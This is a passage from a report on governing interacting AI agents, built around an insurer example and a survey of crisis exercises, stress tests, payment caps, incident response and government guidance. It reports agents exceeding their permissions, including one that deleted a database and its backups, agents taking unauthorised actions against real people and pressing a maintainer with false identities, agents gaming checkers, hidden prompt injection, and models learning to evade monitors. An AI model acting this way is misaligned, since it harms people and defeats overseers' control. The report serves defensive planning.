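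Leveson and Thomas use aviation to show how a controller can be added to a system that lacks one. If airlines chose their own times and routes, too many planes might try to land at the same airport at 5 pm, so air traffic control manages the traffic as a whole, even when this slows some flights. An analyst who finds no controller for the market in repairs can recommend that a regulator or trade body fill that role. But air traffic control works because pilots can be identified and have to follow its instructions. A controller for an open market of agents would first need a way to identify who runs each agent and the power to make them comply.

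## Exercises, robust decisions and triggers for changing course

An insurer that has drawn its control structure and tested its agents still has to decide how much access to give the repairers' agents, and its experts may disagree about how likely trouble is. A regulator responsible for the whole market has the same problem with less information. Both can still plan by rehearsing a crisis with other people, looking for a choice that works tolerably in many futures, or starting with a modest step and agreeing in advance what would make them change course.

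### RAND's rehearsals

RAND runs a series of exercises called Day After AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people. Rich Girven, who works on the series, says it was run 52 times in about a year, using nine scenarios and totalling more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a run, that is an average of 13 or 14 players. According to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, the centre has now run hundreds of such simulations.

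The Robot Insurgency scenario comes closest to the problem of interacting agents. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran it with four groups over two months starting in spring 2025 and reported the results in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. The players acted as the American president's senior security advisers, and a facilitator chaired the meeting as the National Security Advisor. RAND wanted to repeat the exercise with many different groups, so it required no preparation from the players.

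In the first turn, an attack using self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through digital systems worldwide and have started taking over factories.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan. If runaway agents had attacked, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. They couldn't do both, so they also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as hardening critical infrastructure, isolating suspect data centres and planning how to disable dangerous robots.

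All four groups doubted that the government could shut down the affected machines on a large scale. To do so selectively, it would need to know which machines exist and which are most at risk, and to have the cooperation of manufacturers, some of them abroad. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the communications needed to coordinate a response. An insurer could likewise ask whether it has a complete list of its own agents, who can stop each one, and whether the order to stop travels over a system that the agents can reach.

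The exercise is weaker as evidence of what would work. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials, and 11 of them made up the fourth group, so the other three groups were mostly analysts. RAND's staff drew the findings from notes of the discussions, so the lists of desired capabilities record what players thought would help. Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which players might already have a fast way to identify an attacker, which would come closer to testing whether that capability helps.

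The players also had no opponent. They argued with one another, but they all sat on the same committee, and the runaway agents followed a script regardless of what the committee decided. The exercise therefore can't show how agents would react to officials' decisions, though it can show how officials might reason about agents.

The insurer could fix this cheaply by having one team set the payment rules while another plays the repairers' agents and tries to get as much money as possible under those rules. After each round, the first team would change the rules and the second would look for a way around them. But people make poor stand-ins for agents because they get tired, worry about their reputations and can't run a thousand copies of themselves. Language models could play the repairers' agents instead, but they might not behave like the agents that repairers actually use.

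### Stress tests in British finance

Financial regulators have long used stress tests to check whether firms would withstand a severe but plausible shock. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks that automated systems set off (Reuters, *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say*, 2026). Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, had told the lawmakers that such a test would be valuable (Claims Journal, *UK Lawmakers Call for AI Stress Tests on Banks as Risks Mount*, 2026).

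The Bank has adopted part of this. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden (2026), replied that the Bank was not taking a "wait and see" approach and agreed that stress tests are useful. She said the Bank was working to include AI scenarios in its cyber and operational tests, but she did not promise a separate AI test. By November, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), the Bank planned to include a scenario about the most capable AI models in its 2027 test of cyber and operational resilience. The authorities also scheduled an exercise for December 2026 on how they would coordinate during several AI-related incidents at once.

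These tests examine whether firms and authorities can respond to disruption and restore services such as payments. The Treasury Committee, however, had asked about a market shock caused by automated systems. The Bank's system-wide exploratory scenario would suit that question better because it follows one shock through banks, insurers and funds together. In October 2026, unnamed sources said that AI was one option for the next such exercise and that the Bank had not made a decision (Claims Journal, *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector*, 2026). The current exercise includes a fall in the value of AI companies and a delay in the technology, but not AI agents that trade with one another.

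The difference matters because agents could speed up withdrawals and price swings even if each one does what its owner intended, according to the Financial Policy Committee's view as described in Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). A system-wide test can catch some of this if it runs in rounds. After each round, the Bank can add up what the firms say they would sell, work out the effect on prices, and ask the firms what they would do next.

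But a risk manager may not know how the firm's trading agent would respond to a fall in prices of a kind it has never encountered. This uncertainty is one reason for BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), in which central banks observe language-model agents managing portfolios in a simulated market.

### No-regret measures and necessary bets

CIGI and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. It appears to have been more a structured discussion than a game. The organisers combined five rates of AI progress, two levels of controllability and three patterns of competition between leading developers to produce 30 possible futures. They chose five, most of them extreme, and divided the participants into groups to discuss them.

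One of the five scenarios, Precarious Precipice, directly involves interacting agents. In it, by 2030, agents can finish jobs that would take an expert hours or days, and firms and governments have handed them a great deal of work. CIGI warns that unanticipated interactions between agents could create new weaknesses, especially in critical systems. Countries fall behind their rivals if they adopt AI slowly but become fragile if they adopt it widely, and CIGI doubts that any country could keep to a sensible middle course alone.

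CIGI divides its recommendations into "no regrets" policies, which would help in most or all of the futures, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. Monitoring AI incidents and agreeing on emergency procedures are "no regrets" policies. Governments would normally prepare the necessary bets and hold them in reserve, but CIGI thinks governments may need to carry out both kinds as soon as possible, because the stakes are high and the costs "relatively modest".

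That advice is hard to follow when the bets conflict. If AI stalls, CIGI wants governments to remove regulatory obstacles so that firms adopt AI quickly. In Precarious Precipice, it wants joint international limits on the overall level of adoption, if needed. A government can prepare for both futures but can't fully carry out both policies, and CIGI does not estimate what either would cost. RAND's players faced the same difficulty when they had to choose between confronting China and cooperating with it.

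### Robust decisions and regret

Robust decision making, which Lempert helped develop at RAND, is a way to choose between competing options. Analysts list what the planners could do, what they can't control and how they would measure success. They then use a computer model to test each option in hundreds or thousands of futures, and look for what its failures have in common. They might find that an option fails only when traffic between agents grows quickly and most of the agents run on the same AI model. The planners can then change the option or debate whether that combination is believable, which is a narrower question than how likely each future is. The US Bureau of Reclamation used the method in its 2012 study of water supply and demand in the Colorado River basin.

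Planners often compare options by regret, which is the extra loss from not having chosen the best option for the future that actually arrives:

regret of an option in a future = its loss in that future − the smallest loss of any option in that future

Suppose the insurer can open its claims system to every repairer's agent, admit the agents in stages, or wait. In the benign future the agents behave well, in the strained one they learn what the checkers let through, and in the severe one organised fraudsters use them. Waiting costs the same in all three, because staff go on handling the estimates by hand. The table gives invented losses in millions of dollars, with regrets in brackets:

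| Option | Benign | Strained | Severe | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open access | 0 (0) | 40 (20) | 100 (70) | 70 |
| Staged access | 10 (10) | 20 (0) | 40 (10) | 10 |
| Waiting | 30 (30) | 30 (10) | 30 (0) | 30 |

Staged access is the preferred option because its maximum regret is the lowest. It is the best option in only one of the three futures, but in the others it is never more than $10 million worse than the best option in that future.

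Suppose someone on the team suggests a fourth future, in which staging fails. The early stages go well because the trouble appears only once hundreds of agents are connected. The insurer is reassured by the clean results and lets its manual reviewers go. It then loses more than it would have if it had opened access at the start and kept the reviewers.

| Option | Loss if staging fails | Regret in that future | Largest regret across all four |
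| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open access | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Staged access | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| Waiting | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Adding the fourth future makes waiting the preferred option, even though none of the earlier numbers changed and nobody said that this future was likely. Whoever draws up the list of futures therefore has a good deal of control over the decision. The rule for choosing also matters. A board that looked at the largest loss instead of the largest regret would have preferred waiting from the beginning, since waiting never costs more than $30 million and staged access can cost $40 million.

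The insurer can make the dispute more manageable by asking how likely the fourth future would have to be to change the decision. If the original three futures are equally likely, staged access loses about $23.3 million on average across them, compared with $30 million for waiting. If q is the probability that staging fails, the expected loss from staged access is

23.3 × (1 − q) + 90 × q

This reaches 30 when q is 0.1, so the experts only need to agree on whether the probability is above or below 10%. They may disagree even on that, but they will at least be arguing about a specific way staging could go wrong.

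The insurer could also improve the staged-access option. Suppose a daily cap on total payments to repairers' agents adds $5 million to its cost in the first three futures but limits the loss to $45 million if staging fails. The losses across the four futures are then $15 million, $25 million, $45 million and $45 million, and the largest regret is $15 million, half that of waiting. The method is more useful for finding such improvements than for choosing from a fixed list of options.

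Even thousands of simulated futures still depend on what the analysts included in the model. A computer can vary how fast the agents learn or how many repairers join, if the model contains those quantities. If the model has no way for agents to message one another, none of the runs will include an unplanned message board like the one in the Hugging Face incident. A thousand futures from one model can therefore miss the same possibility as five written scenarios, while looking far more thorough.

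### Pathways, signposts and triggers

The insurer doesn't have to treat any of its options as final. In adaptive pathways planning, planners map several sequences of actions and work out when each action would stop being good enough. They choose signposts (quantities to monitor) and triggers (the values at which they start the next action). *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes a well-known version, using the Rhine delta as its example. The Dutch government's Delta Programme plans flood protection and freshwater supply in a similar way, taking the steps it needs soon and keeping larger ones available for later.

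The British Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan protects London and the estuary from tidal floods. In 2012, the agency set out several options for eventually replacing or strengthening the Thames Barrier, and the conditions that would call for each, instead of choosing one then. It monitors ten indicators, including sea level and the state of the defences, and reviews the plan regularly. If the sea rises faster than expected, the agency can bring the later steps forward.

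A trigger has to come early enough for the next action to be ready in time. Suppose a barrier protects a city until the sea has risen 90 centimetres, a new one takes 30 years to build, and the sea rises by 1 centimetre a year. The city must start building when the rise reaches 60 centimetres.

Systems of agents leave less time to respond because the number of agents can grow exponentially. Suppose the insurer can supervise 1,000 exchanges an hour with repairers' agents and would need six months to install stronger controls. If traffic doubles every two months, it will double three times before the controls are ready, so the insurer has to start installing them when traffic reaches 125 exchanges an hour. If traffic doubles every month, it has to start at about 16. A trigger at 500, half the limit, would leave only two months at the slower growth rate and one month at the faster.

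### What a trigger for many agents would measure

AI developers' safety frameworks already contain something like triggers. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* defined "High" and "Critical" capability levels for areas such as hacking and biological weapons. A model that reached High needed adequate safeguards before release, and one that reached Critical also needed them during development. The test results are the signpost, the capability level is the trigger and the safeguards are the next action.

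Developers can also act before they are sure. In May 2025, Anthropic hadn't established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the relevant threshold, but it applied stricter protections because it could no longer rule that out. A trigger of this kind causes more false alarms, but it gives developers more time.

These thresholds mostly concern what one model can do. The risk from a population of agents also depends on how many there are, what they can reach, how many share a model and how quickly people can stop them. None of those quantities has to change the score of any single model. The insurer might use the following triggers, with values that are again invented:

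| Signpost | Problem it would detect | Trigger | Next action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted bad claims that pass all three checkers | Checkers that fail together | More than 30 of 2,000 | Add a check based on fixed rules |
| Connections missing from the control diagram | Links that nobody planned | Any | Cut the link until staff have reviewed it |
| Share of estimates from agents on one model | A single flaw that affects many repairers | Over half | Lower the limit on automatic payments |
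| Payments made between an alarm and a stop | Too little time to intervene | More than 60 | Slow the payments down |

Under the beta-factor model, about 20 of the 2,000 planted claims should get through at a β of 0.2 and about 50 at a β of 0.5. If the insurer set its trigger at more than 30 getting through, it would get a false alarm in about one test in 70 when β is 0.2 and would very rarely miss a β of 0.5.

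The insurer can measure three of these signposts itself. It can't see which models the repairers use unless they disclose it, and only a regulator or trade body with several firms' data could monitor how parts suppliers' agents respond to one another.

British regulators have begun collecting data that could serve as such a signpost. Business Quarter reports that in their October 2026 survey of financial firms, 46% of respondents to the full survey had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The Financial Policy Committee wants safeguards to grow with the authority firms give agents, which is the idea behind an adaptive pathway. In that account, however, the committee doesn't tie a particular safeguard to any of these percentages.

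The survey would also be a slow trigger. Breeden describes it as biennial, and if the 2% doubled every six months, it would reach 32% by the next edition. The survey counts firms that have agents but doesn't measure how much those agents interact, which could differ greatly between two markets with the same percentage.

### What governments have done so far

Governments have used all of these methods, but hardly any of them on interacting AI agents. This was the position in late November 2026:

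| Method | Applied to interacting agents | Planned or proposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crisis exercises | Officials played RAND's scenario of runaway agents, which RAND initiated; the Canadian government co-hosted a workshop that touched on interactions | The British authorities' December exercise on simultaneous AI-related incidents |
| Stress tests | None of a market in which AI agents respond to one another | A frontier AI scenario in the Bank of England's 2027 cyber test; AI as one option for a later system-wide exercise |
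| Robust decision making | No published government application is apparent | A proposal for this use; governments have applied it to water and climate |
| Adaptive pathways | No published government application is apparent | A proposal for this use; Dutch and British authorities apply it to floods |

This record is thin, but that is not a reason to dismiss the methods. Governments have had little to apply them to, because interacting agents are still rare in business and the Financial Policy Committee considers their use in systemically important financial functions limited. Experience with flood plans can't simply substitute for experience with agents, because agents may react to a plan in ways the sea does not.

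### Agents that respond to triggers, and rivals that ignore them

Repairers' agents can adapt to a trigger, for example by stopping at nine resubmissions if the insurer blocks them at ten. Planted claims are harder to game because the repairers' agents never handle them. The insurer could also vary some limits at random, although this would annoy honest repairers, who might reasonably object to rules they can't see.

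A signpost may also miss the event. Victims' complaints, for instance, would not have revealed some of the break-ins by Anthropic's models. Players in another RAND scenario seem to have had similar worries about noticing trouble late. They proposed monitoring the spread of AI capabilities and building early warning systems for biological threats (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*).

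Even a trigger that works is useful only if someone acts on it. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and that it would announce any adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. This position is defensible, because one company's restraint protects people less if the same capability is available elsewhere. But it lets the least careful developer influence what the others do. The same pressure is why CIGI doubts that any one country could hold to a middle course on adoption.

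Unlike the Environment Agency, the insurer could lose customers if a competitor opened its system to every repairer's agent and paid claims a week sooner. Its managers would then find reasons to raise the trigger just as traffic approached it. Some revisions would be right, since the measure behind a trigger can become uninformative, but outsiders can't easily distinguish those from revisions made to keep up with competitors. The insurer could write into its contracts that repairers' agents return to the previous stage when a trigger is reached, and let its board change the trigger only at a fixed yearly review.

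## Limiting harm that was not predicted

A trigger helps only with problems that someone thought to measure. The insurer can prepare for other problems by limiting the harm a failure could do, whatever its cause. A household fuse, for example, cuts the current when too much flows, so the electrician who fits it doesn't have to predict whether the cause will be a faulty kettle or a nail through a cable.

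Narrow permissions, reversible actions, gradual rollouts, monitoring, and ways to stop an agent and recover afterwards can help limit harm that nobody predicted. These measures are not new, but governments stress them for AI agents partly because they doubt that anyone can predict enough of the risks. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* quotes the agencies' warning that complex models can behave in ways their creators did not foresee, making it difficult to fully assess security risks before deployment.

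### A daily cap on payments

Suppose the insurer pays $1,000 on an average claim. With a million claims a year, about $2.7 million leaves its account on an ordinary day. It asks its bank to refuse any payment that would bring the day's total above $4 million. If the payment agent then fails in the worst possible way and sends every dollar to the wrong account, the insurer loses at most:

daily cap × days until someone stops the payments

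If it takes two days to stop them, the limit is $8 million. Calculating this doesn't require a failure rate, β or a list of failure modes. The limit holds whether the agent misreads claims, obeys a forged instruction or colludes with a repairer's agent. Splitting a bill into small payments avoids the two-day hold on large payments but not the cap, which applies to the total.

The insurer's cap should cover any 24-hour period. If the total resets at midnight, an agent could pay out $4 million just before and another $4 million just after. The cap should also apply to the account rather than to each agent, or ten copies of the payment agent could pay out $40 million. The bank has to enforce it, because an agent may ignore a limit that exists only in its instructions. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) also prefers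 limits that software enforces to limits written into a prompt.

The weak part of the formula is the number of days before someone notices the failure. If that took a year, the cap would allow a loss of $1.46 billion. The insurer can shorten this period by making the agent's authority expire. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, that works this way. Before each monthly run, the personnel director issues an authorisation that covers only that run and caps the bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. The insurer's payment agent could likewise lose its authority every evening and regain it only after staff have compared the day's payments with the claims. The bound would still assume that staff notice when something is wrong, but the insurer can test that assumption.

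The cap does not stop small, steady losses. If a fifth of the checkers' misses have a shared cause, the insurer makes about 101 bad payments a year, which would cost it about $101,000 without coming near the cap. The insurer still needs its fault tree and planted claims to reduce these losses.

The cap also doesn't limit harm that doesn't involve paying out money. An agent could leak customers' medical records, reject honest claims or clear an unsafe car for the road. The cap can also cause harm. If a storm brings three days' worth of claims at once, about $8.2 million falls due, and the cap delays more than half of it when claimants most need the money. Staff could raise the cap after a storm, but fraudsters would then have a reason to strike after storms. The insurer can at least set the cap using its records of busy days, which are far more plentiful than its records of agents failing.

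### Mistakes that people can undo

Some organisations already decide how much freedom an agent gets without estimating how often it will fail. IMDA reports that Dayos, an automation company, uses an agent for its internal IT requests. The company scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem, but an engineer has to approve the repair. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

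An action is reversible only until its effects have spread, so the review has to happen before then. Dayos lets its agent grant access to the company's systems by itself, because the company can withdraw the access later, and a reviewer audits a sample of the agent's decisions biweekly. But somebody who wrongly gets access can copy files before the audit, and withdrawing the access doesn't bring the files back. The insurer's two-day hold avoids this problem because staff can still cancel a payment that hasn't left.

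The means of recovery also have to be out of the agent's reach. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes an incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car businesses. An agent encountered mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted an entire production database, along with the backups that would have let the company restore it. According to the company's chief executive, the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking a user.

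A gradual rollout limits an organisation's exposure to failures it hasn't yet found. In October 2025, Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, gave coding agents to its own employees first. It allowed them only on lower-risk systems and blocked their connections to outside tools. In the second phase, it plans to extend them to other agencies and later to contractors. IMDA reports that the first phase revealed network configuration problems and overloaded human approvers. That phase could not reveal problems that appear only when many more agents interact, which is also why staged access looked worse in the insurer's fourth future.

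Organisations also have to decide what happens when a control is unavailable. IMDA suggests denying an action by default if, for example, the human supervisor is unreachable. This is one more reason for the insurer to require explicit approval from all three checkers. Under that rule, a missing answer blocks the action even if nobody had listed the cause.

### Advice from Singapore and the Five Eyes

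Singapore's government launched the IMDA framework in January 2026, and IMDA revised it in May after comments from more than 60 companies. IMDA regards most of the underlying risks as familiar from software and language models. The framework still defines risk by likelihood and impact, but it adds factors such as reversibility, autonomy and the complexity of the whole system. It asks organisations to limit what an agent can do, make named people accountable, test and monitor the agent, and train its users. The framework is not binding, and the law firm CMS calls it a best-practice guide in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*.

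The May version added a section on systemic and multi-agent risks, which cites the 2025 report by Reid and colleagues. IMDA leaves open how far these risks differ in kind from those of single agents. It recommends that organisations test agents together as well as individually, have them communicate in fixed formats and limit the memory they share. It also still recommends keeping a central list of agents, so that organisations don't lose track of any they may need to stop.

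The Five Eyes agencies are more restrictive. In the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's edition of their guidance, they tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task is worth doing at all, since dropping it may be safer than automating it. Until standards mature, they want organisations to expect agents to behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility, and risk containment over efficiency gains", as ASIS International quotes them.

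The two sets of advice lead to different decisions about the insurer. Claims contain personal data and payments move money, so a strict reading of the Five Eyes guidance would keep the payment agent away from live claims. IMDA might allow this use, since one of its examples is a payroll agent that moves money within tight limits. The Five Eyes position is easier to defend while evidence is thin. But the same agencies acknowledge that agents already support mission-critical systems, and organisations that use them this way need advice on containing agents more than advice to start with harmless tasks.

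### The EU's Code and the American practices

The safety chapter of the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) applies to companies that develop the most capable AI models. Developers that sign the Code agree to write scenarios of how a model could cause large-scale harm, model those risks, monitor the model after release and report serious incidents. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign have to show in another way that they meet their legal duties under the EU's AI Act.

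The Code lists collusion, miscoordination and conflict with other AI systems among the model tendencies that can create risk. Hammond and colleagues use the same three categories. But the Code makes each model's developer responsible for assessing these tendencies, and that developer may know a great deal about its own model but very little about the agents it will interact with at an insurer.

The United States has concentrated on what to do after an agent exceeds its limits. On 16 October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the cyber agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for such incidents. The guidance from Singapore and the Five Eyes came out months earlier, although the National Law Review calls the US practices the first government effort to help designers and deployers reduce the risks of agents.

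| Text | Main request | Addressed to | Force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore's framework | Assess the risks, then limit what each agent can do | Organisations that deploy agents | Voluntary |
| Five Eyes guidance | Keep agents to low-risk tasks and put containment before efficiency | Governments, critical infrastructure and industry | Advisory |
| EU Code of Practice | Write scenarios, model risks, monitor models and report incidents | Developers of the most capable models | Voluntary to sign, but the law behind it is binding |
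| American practices | Prepare for incidents, stop the agents, investigate and report | Mainly organisations that train or test highly capable agents | Voluntary |

Of the four texts, the EU's Code relies most on predicting harm and has the firmest legal backing. The other three put more weight on containment, but they create no rules that insurers must follow.

### What counts as a control incident

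The American agencies use the term "SI control incident" because the administration now calls AI "super intelligence". According to The National Law Review, such an incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures meant to define the task or keep the agents under human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary told the agent to act that way. A near-miss is an event that fell short of an incident but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

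The agencies include unauthorised financial transactions among their examples, so the definition would cover a payment agent that sent money to an account it chose itself. The definition fits some failures between agents less well, such as the changed estimate and the double compensation, where the insurer's agents all followed their instructions. The breach of the compensation cap might be covered because the definition includes implicit policies, but a strict reader could reply that neither agent did anything uninstructed. If the insurer recorded only control incidents, its records might omit the same failures that tests of single agents miss.

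The agencies' recommended practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. They advise operators to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses in the operators' controls, and to start or resume a run only if senior leaders accept the risk. After an incident, operators should pause similar agents and find out whether those were involved, which makes sense if the agents are copies with the same flaw. The agencies also recommend that people verify the key facts and that models from a different family than the original model cross-check them. This gives some protection against shared blind spots, though models from different families also share many errors.

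Before restarting the agents, operators should check that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. If an incident happens during training, a developer who trains the model not to do whatever the monitor detected may teach it to avoid detection instead. The agencies therefore ask for recovery procedures that neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect.

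### Whether ordinary incident response is enough

NIST's Internal Report 8621 summarises a workshop in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. In a passage that MeriTalk quotes, NIST warns that traditional incident response "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply it to AI.

The workshop's participants gave several reasons, according to ExecutiveGov. Security staff usually contain an intrusion by isolating the affected computer, but an agent may keep acting through other connected services it has access to. Investigators struggle to reproduce what happened, because the same model can respond differently under similar conditions. And the records they need may belong to a model provider or cloud company. If the insurer's payment agent ran on a rented model, the insurer would have to secure a right to those records in its contract before anything went wrong.

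NIST last revised its standard guidance on responding to incidents in April 2025 (NIST, 2025). The guidance is about cybersecurity, but an AI system can cause harm without any breach, for instance by making an unsafe decision. NIST therefore plans to update the guidance and is considering a second part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. That part could cover the changed estimate and the double compensation, which do not fit well under the term "control incident". According to MeriTalk, NIST has set no deadlines for this work.

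All this supports extending the existing methods more than abandoning them. The October practices build on the same NIST guidance, and rebuilding a system from a trusted copy is ordinary security work. Containment changes more. Isolating a computer may not be enough, so responders need to cancel an agent's permissions wherever it holds them, which requires an up-to-date list of those permissions.

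### Instructions hidden in a claim

The agencies exclude actions that an adversary caused, such as those that follow from instructions hidden in a document. This makes sense in principle because the remedies differ. If a claimant's file contained a hidden order to approve the claim, the insurer should change how its checkers treat outside text, whereas if a checker approved bad claims without one, the problem is in the checker itself.

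During an incident, staff may see only that money is leaving the account. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* relays an expert's argument that investigators rarely know at first why an agent acted, but they do have the identity it used, its permissions and a log of its actions. The expert works at BeyondTrust, which sells identity security and so profits from attention to identity, but the point is sound. In either case, the insurer should stop the payments, cancel the agent's permissions and save the logs, and classify the incident later.

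The classification still matters for reporting, and interacting agents make it harder. Suppose a hidden instruction deceives the intake agent, which then tells the payment agent to skip the checks. The payment agent never saw the claimant's file and followed an instruction from an agent it normally obeys. An investigator who looked only at the payment agent might record a control incident, while one who traced the message back would record an attack. In the Hugging Face incident, agents read messages from other agents that were already attacking. The senders were neither the operator nor, in the usual sense, an adversary. If organisations classify such cases differently, nobody can safely combine their statistics.

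### People outside the organisation

The October practices are mainly for organisations that train or test agents. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that this leaves victims dangerously exposed.

The criticism is partly fair. The agencies do ask operators to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, and to share timelines and transcripts with them, even if the agent used those systems only to reach its final target. But an operator can notify only the victims it knows about. Anthropic's first search of its own records, for example, missed an incident. The agencies also recommend a channel for outsiders to report suspicious activity, but this helps only if the outsiders can tell whose agent it was.

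People outside a test or deployment can sometimes be the last control on harm from AI agents. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute gave agents a hacking challenge, deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards. According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, agents took unauthorised actions against real projects or people in 10 of 122 runs. In one run, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The outcome depended on the judgement of the maintainer, who was not part of the experiment. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. Because of the test conditions, 10 in 122 is not a failure rate for commercial agents.

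Victims may also have to do part of the recovery. Lebanon24 describes a leak at OpenCode, whose hosted service stored users' access keys for AI providers. The leak affected 1.4% of users, and some reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. OpenCode could fix its own service, but only the company that issued a key could cancel it, and the account holder, who might not know about the leak, had to request this. Similarly, if the insurer's agents leaked customers' bank details, stopping the agents would not protect those customers, so the insurer would have to tell them quickly what to do.

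### Stopping agents in time

Participants in NIST's workshop warned that agents may fail faster than people can respond. If the payment agent got stuck in a loop and made 1,000 payments a minute, it would reach the $4 million cap in four minutes. A staff member might take that long to open the alert. The cap would still work because it takes effect without human action.

The October practices therefore include automatic shutdown of the affected runs. However, false alarms can make automatic stops disruptive. A monitor that wrongly flagged 0.1% of good payments would raise about 1,000 false alarms a year, compared with 101 bad payments, so false alarms would outnumber real ones by about ten to one even if the monitor caught every bad payment. If each alarm stopped all payments, false alarms would halt the insurer's business nearly three times a day, and staff would soon look for a way to switch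 the monitor off.

A better design matches the response to the seriousness of the alarm. One suspicious payment could wait for review while the others continue, and only a sudden rise in total payments would stop the whole system. IMDA similarly recommends scheduled reviews for minor alerts and a temporary halt for serious ones. The Japan AI Safety Institute adds that organisations may suspend far more than necessary if they can't tell how far an incident has spread. With a reliable record of which claims each agent handled, the insurer might have to delay only a few hundred honest claimants instead of all of them.

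Human reviewers are still useful for decisions that can wait, as long as they check each one properly. IMDA suggests tracking how often they overrule an agent and how quickly they respond, since reviewers who rarely overrule it may be approving everything. The agent may also usually be right, so the insurer could plant a few bad claims among those under review and see whether the reviewers catch them.

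### Agents that someone else runs

The insurer can shut down its own agents and stop accepting messages from a repairer's agent, but it can't shut that agent down. If it blocks the agent, the repairer can still send the same inflated bill to another insurer. In a federation, the members could agree by contract to suspend an agent when another member reports a problem. In an open environment, the insurer may not know whom to contact.

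Some companies reduce this exposure by keeping agents apart. By default, the drug company MSD restricts the agents in products it buys to the vendor's own platform, because the vendor may not have tested actions across platforms. This loses some of the convenience of connected agents but results in fewer untested interactions. The insurer could also keep agents apart by accepting estimates only through a fixed form, though repairers might prefer an insurer that lets their agents negotiate.

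Shared records would help with failures that recur across companies. Eurasia Review published a proposal for incident reports that organisations in different countries could compare. Each report would cover the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. If insurers pooled reports of near-misses in this way, each would have more cases to count. But a company gains little from reporting its own near-misses when its competitors do not report theirs. In the United States, Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill in September 2026 to create an independent board that would investigate major cyber incidents and emerging AI risks, but the board would have no regulatory powers.

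Some harm would produce no incident to report. For example, parts suppliers' pricing agents could settle on higher prices, a risk that IMDA also mentions, while each agent stayed within its permissions and below every cap. No supplier would have a reason to stop its agent, and the insurer would see only a rising average bill.

### Evidence that the controls reduce harm

A cap needs less evidence than most safety measures because, if the bank enforces it, the maximum loss can be calculated. The benefit of monitoring, approvals and gradual rollouts has to be measured, and the case studies in Singapore's framework provide little evidence of it. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence costs. Cyber Sierra, whose agents fill in security questionnaires, reports cutting more than 100 hours of work to 15 minutes. Neither figure measures how many mistakes the controls prevented.

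Surveys also don't establish how well the controls work. IT Brew cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 65% of enterprises reported at least one harmful incident involving agents. Judging the controls also requires knowing whether companies with stricter ones had fewer incidents. A NIST report on monitoring AI after deployment (2026) records repeated calls for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring, which could provide that comparison.

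The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which Anthropic added a notice forbidding access, and from others in which Ma and colleagues repaired their workflows. The unwanted behaviour became much rarer in both cases, but the researchers already knew about those failures. It is harder to test whether containment limits a failure that nobody designed it for, because an organisation can observe that only when something unexpected happens.

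The insurer can rehearse part of this by having a test agent send harmless payments to accounts the insurer owns, without warning the staff on duty, and timing how long the staff take to notice and stop the payments. The measured time would replace the guess of two days in the formula for the cap. If staff stopped the payments within 24 hours, the insurer's maximum loss would fall from $8 million to $4 million. If nobody noticed for a week, the maximum loss would be $28 million, and the insurer would know to fix its monitoring before adjusting the cap.
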